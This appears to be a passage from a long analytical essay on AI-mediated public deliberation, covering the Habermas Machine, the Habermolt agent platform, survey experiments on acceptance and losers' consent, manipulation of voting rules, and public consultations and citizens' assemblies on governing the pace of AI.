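The experiment is evidence that AI can improve an exchange of reasons between people, but it is not evidence for the Habermas Machine, because it did not involve a mediator or a group statement. If the members of a group reflected with a chatbot and argued with one another before asking a machine for a draft, the complaint that participants never responded to one another would no longer apply.

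*Habermolt*, by contrast, is a public platform that takes people out of most of the discussion. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins deliberations in their absence. There it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and can propose its own. Users may not know that a particular deliberation is happening. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The similarity comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's view may be displacing the user's.

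Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote, but some may not have read it.

Elected politicians also argue on behalf of absent people, so delegation is not a fatal flaw in itself. *Habermolt* identifies a deeper difficulty. A central justification for deliberation is that it changes people's preferences through reasons, and the paper cannot yet show whether its platform does this for its users. Even if an agent reached the same conclusion its user would have, the user might have no reasons to offer someone on the losing side.

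### The link to the wider public

Even if the thousand residents really had deliberated, everyone else in their town would still have to live with the result, which raises Lafont's objection about blind deference. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that digital deliberation can grow to include more people, narrowing the gap between those who take part and those a decision affects.

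However, some of the deference would return as the number of participants grew. If everyone in a town of 100,000 took part at tables of ten, the machine would need five layers of statements instead of three. Each person would know the arguments at their own table but would have to trust the drafts to represent what the other 99,990 people thought. Publishing every layer would help, much like Fishkin's proposal to publish the reasons for a shift in opinion, but few people would read far beyond their own branch.

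Palomo Hernández thinks organised groups matter more than the number of participants. Parties, unions and campaigns carry arguments between a small forum and the wider public, but the Habermas Machine, which takes in individuals one at a time, has no place for them. He also draws on theorists such as Chantal Mouffe, who regard conflict as an unavoidable part of politics. A union and an employer can understand each other perfectly and still want different shares of the same money, and a well-drafted statement won't change which of them has more power.

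This objection also applies to most human-run assemblies, which select individuals by lot and largely bypass organised interests. Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms extend to other "orchestrated" forms of deliberation, though he thinks AI reproduces or worsens the problems. The technology does not have to bypass organisations. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a party could use an AI mediator to draft its platform, and that rival parties or even states could use one to negotiate a shared text. The conflict between the organisations would then stay in the open.

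Much depends on how a statement is used. Tessler and colleagues consider informal uses, such as improving online discussion or helping the public set the agenda for a citizens' assembly, and uses closer to government, such as negotiating the wording of legislation. In 2024, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argued for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, though they thought the models could strengthen the informal public sphere.

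Habermas's theory gives some support to that line. In the informal sphere, an AI draft is one contribution among many, and anyone who finds it misleading can say so. If a council treated the same draft as its citizens' agreement, the procedure would substitute for the consent of everyone affected, and any flaw in the procedure would weaken the case that the decision binds them.

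## Public acceptance, control of the mediator and decisions about AI

A council that wanted its residents to deliberate through an AI mediator would first have to persuade them to join. The 2024 experiments are weak evidence of whether they would, because the researchers paid participants.

### Willingness to take part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested how 1,850 German adults reacted to the prospect of AI in online deliberation. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and wrote short descriptions of 12 deliberation tasks, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and combining participants' opinions. Each respondent read six of the descriptions. AI tools did the task in three of them, chosen at random, and human moderators did it in the other three. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would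 be in joining such a session and how good they expected it to be.

When AI did the task, willingness to join was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. Both effects are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. The share of people interested in joining fell from 47% to 40%, and the share with a favourable view of the quality fell from 57% to 48%.

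People's opinions of AI influenced this "AI penalty", but their opinions of technology in general had no detectable influence. The willingness penalty grew by 0.13 for each extra point on an index of how risky people thought AI was for society. By that estimate, it would be about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI. Of the 761 respondents who rejected an AI-run session at least once, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

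The respondents never used an AI system, and some might have liked one if they had. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch count this as a strength of the design, since people who stay away from a deliberation never try the system and so can't be won over by it. A more serious limitation is that the survey compared AI with a human doing the same job. In a deliberation among thousands of people, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator may be no mediator, and the survey did not include that comparison.

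### Accepting a decision after losing

Perceived legitimacy matters most among people whose side has lost. Political scientists call their acceptance of the result losers' consent, and Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to increase it in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Their 181 participants, all American online workers, voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier done a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. The researchers recruited the other half later, only to vote.

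About half of each set, chosen at random, saw a display after each vote that placed interviewees on a scale by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to look at three people from different parts of the scale, and could hear recordings of them describing their own experiences.

Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this by showing supporters of the higher minimum wage a selection of interviewees who on average opposed it, and showing opponents a selection who on average supported it.

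Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, though that estimate is less certain. Among people who had done the interview, the effect on trust was only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. They may also have already differed from the others, since they had agreed to take part twice. The weaker effect is still worrying for the use of such a display in real deliberations, where all the participants will have contributed their views.

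People who saw no display learned almost nothing about why they had lost, so a simple written explanation might have produced some of the same benefit. The display had no measurable effect on people's support for the policies, which suggests it did not work by persuading them that the decision was right.

The experiment also shows how much perceived and normative legitimacy can differ. The display increased people's trust in a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, and one stopped worrying after hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had chosen which ones to include so that the average would fit the result. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but a less scrupulous operator could use the same method to win consent for a decision it had already made.

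*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment that, unlike the previous two studies, compares deliberation with and without AI. In spring 2026, about 400 university students in Finland deliberated about the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints, then compared their knowledge, attitudes and trust. The abstract describes this design but gives no results.

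### Who controls the mediator

Whoever runs an AI mediator can influence the outcome without falsifying anybody's opinion. In the earlier example of five people divided over the voting age, averaging their scores selected voting at 16 in local elections only, while the Schulze method selected voting at 16 in all elections. An operator who knew roughly what people thought could pick the rule that gave the answer they wanted, and could defend either rule as fair.

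The choice of language model also matters. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey responses from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. She worries that if such models drafted a text on behalf of humanity, it would reflect "one narrow cultural corner".

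Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes standards for AI summaries of public opinion. A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and have a clear connection to a real decision. Readers should be able to trace it back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it.

Fulay and colleagues built a correction button, like the one Tessler and colleagues suggest, that let people contest the model's prediction of their view. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time. At that rate the model would misplace about 180 people in a consultation of 1,000, so a correction button would be useful. But participants who had the button still received a rigged result, because they could correct only their own entry and had no control over which other people they saw.

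An independent auditor would need access to all the entries to catch that sort of manipulation. With every participant's final ranking, the auditor could easily recount the Habermas Machine's last vote. Checking the earlier stages would be much harder, because the auditor would have to judge whether the 16 candidate drafts covered a fair range and whether the reward model had predicted everyone's preferences equally well.

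Landemore suggests having several models debate the text, which could leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. She concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

### Participants who misstate their views

Participants can also try to manipulate the result. Rankings remove the reward for exaggeration, but people can still gain by lying about the order of their preferences.

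Suppose seven people are choosing between A (votes at 16 for all elections), B (votes at 16 for local elections only) and C (keep the voting age at 18). Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, B wins, because it beats A by 4–3 and C by 5–2. Now suppose A's three supporters falsely rank B last. B still beats A by 4–3, but C now beats B by 5–2, and A beats C by 5–2. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by giving the least weight to the narrowest victory, B's over A, so A wins.

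The trick would have backfired if B's two supporters had preferred C to A, because C, the option A's supporters liked least, would then have won. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that somebody can sometimes gain by lying under any voting rule that involves no chance and lets three or more options win, unless one person dictates the result.

Members of a five-person group write their first opinions without seeing anyone else's, so a member trying to manipulate the result would mostly be guessing how the others would vote. A campaign with hundreds of members in a large consultation would have a much better idea, and could tell its members what to write. The reward model predicts people's rankings from their written opinions, so the campaign could defeat a compromise in the simulated election before any participant had seen it.

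In the 2024 experiments, the critique stage gave minorities more influence. This is good when people are sincere, but it could also reward those who exaggerate their objections. In a live discussion, other participants can at least question an objection that sounds invented.

### Consultations run by AI companies

Most AI companies have a very large stake in decisions about AI, but no obvious stake in questions such as the voting age. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions about AI without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. If an AI company's model drafted a public statement on such a pause, people would have good reason to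 distrust the draft even if it was fair.

The German study found that people worried about AI were especially reluctant to join AI-run deliberations. It did not cover deliberations on AI policy, but it seems reasonable to infer that an AI-run deliberation on that subject would attract too few of the people most likely to want a pause. The bias would probably be modest, given the size of the effects, but balancing the group by age, sex and education would not remove it, because the reluctance depended on attitudes to AI. Organisers could also balance the group by those attitudes, or offer some tables with human moderators.

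Several AI companies have already consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted on short statements through Pol.is, so no AI mediator wrote a text for them to agree on. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. According to Landemore, this model was less biased in some areas than the version trained on principles Anthropic had written itself.

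That effect is real, but the exercise did not bind Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its model Claude. A small internal team had written it with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support and urges the company to finish what it started.

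Meta has put more emphasis on getting people to talk to each other. In 2022, it ran small-group online discussions with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. It held two more forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, covering topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore wants Meta to turn these "one-off pilots" into a permanent institution.

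An obvious criticism of such exercises is that they are public relations. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* makes a related complaint about OpenAI's programme, calling it "too anodyne". It predicted that the discussions would centre on questions that AI labs already regarded as a nuisance. On this view, a company gets help with awkward decisions about what its chatbot should say while keeping control of the decisions it cares about, such as when to release a model.

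The charge that these consultations were publicity exercises is partly fair. Anthropic did train a model on what people told it, which goes beyond publicity. But the consultations were mainly about how products should behave, not whether or how fast to build them, and the companies were free to ignore the answers.

Governments have run consultations on AI too. California's Office of Data and Innovation hosts Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform where residents have deliberated about AI's effects on work and society. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels sees it as a working example of online deliberation about AI. He also notes that Tino Cuéllar, a key figure in its design, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This is not evidence that the platform is biased, but it shows that public deliberation and the AI industry are small fields that share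 some of the same people.

Taiwan's government held an assembly in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes of real people. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, then chose 447 people to match the population. They met online at tables of ten. The AI system displayed transcripts, summarised the discussion, limited interruptions to five seconds and, as Tang puts it, reminded "quiet people to speak up". A proposal went forward only if everyone at the table could accept it.

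The AI had a much smaller role here than the Habermas Machine does, since participants had to convince one another directly. The rule keeps out extreme proposals but also lets one stubborn person block an idea the other nine support. The AI still wrote summaries, which the organisers would have needed to check.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. In her August 2026 essay, Landemore says there may no longer be time to start with in-person assemblies around the world, and she proposes three stages instead.

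AI companies would first use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could approve, change or replace the text. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

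The first stage depends on the companies because nobody else has regular contact with so many people. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, but people who avoid AI altogether could not have taken part. Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. In the United States, that correction took more than a century, and Landemore herself argues that decisions about AI are urgent.

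A month later, Landemore (2026) took up the narrower question of the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Tang. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that development should slow down. Landemore and Tang think good intentions won't slow it, because each company fears its competitors and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

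They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose two labs would each gain 4 from slowing down together, 3 from racing whatever the other does, and 0 from slowing down alone. Slowing down is then the better choice for a lab that thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. If both labs are that confident in each other, they can slow down without a world government forcing them to.

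Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires a way to verify what labs are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs appoint these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the evaluators' reports. The essay therefore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

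Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the other lab slowed down were worth 5, a lab would do better to race even if it trusted its rival to slow down. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from winning might disagree. An assembly might change that calculation by making it politically damaging to race, though it would have no power to stop anyone.

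*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that assemblies are better suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which they can take their time over, than to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Under that division, citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical evaluators would check whether a lab had exceeded it.

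Tang wants to slow down only some kinds of AI. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, that computing power intended for poorly understood systems should go to them instead, and that every check on AI should be open and verifiable. An assembly would therefore have to consider which kinds of AI to slow down, a question that a poll on a general pause can't answer. Frazier (2026), introducing an October interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly notes that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals.

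Tang's rule for the Taiwanese assembly was that "AI only facilitates", whereas Landemore's August plan has AI write the first draft. Tang's stricter rule seems better for an assembly on the pace of AI, because such an assembly would be valuable for its independence. If an American lab's model drafted the assembly's conclusions, the Chinese government would have the same reason to distrust them as it has to distrust evaluators hired by the labs.
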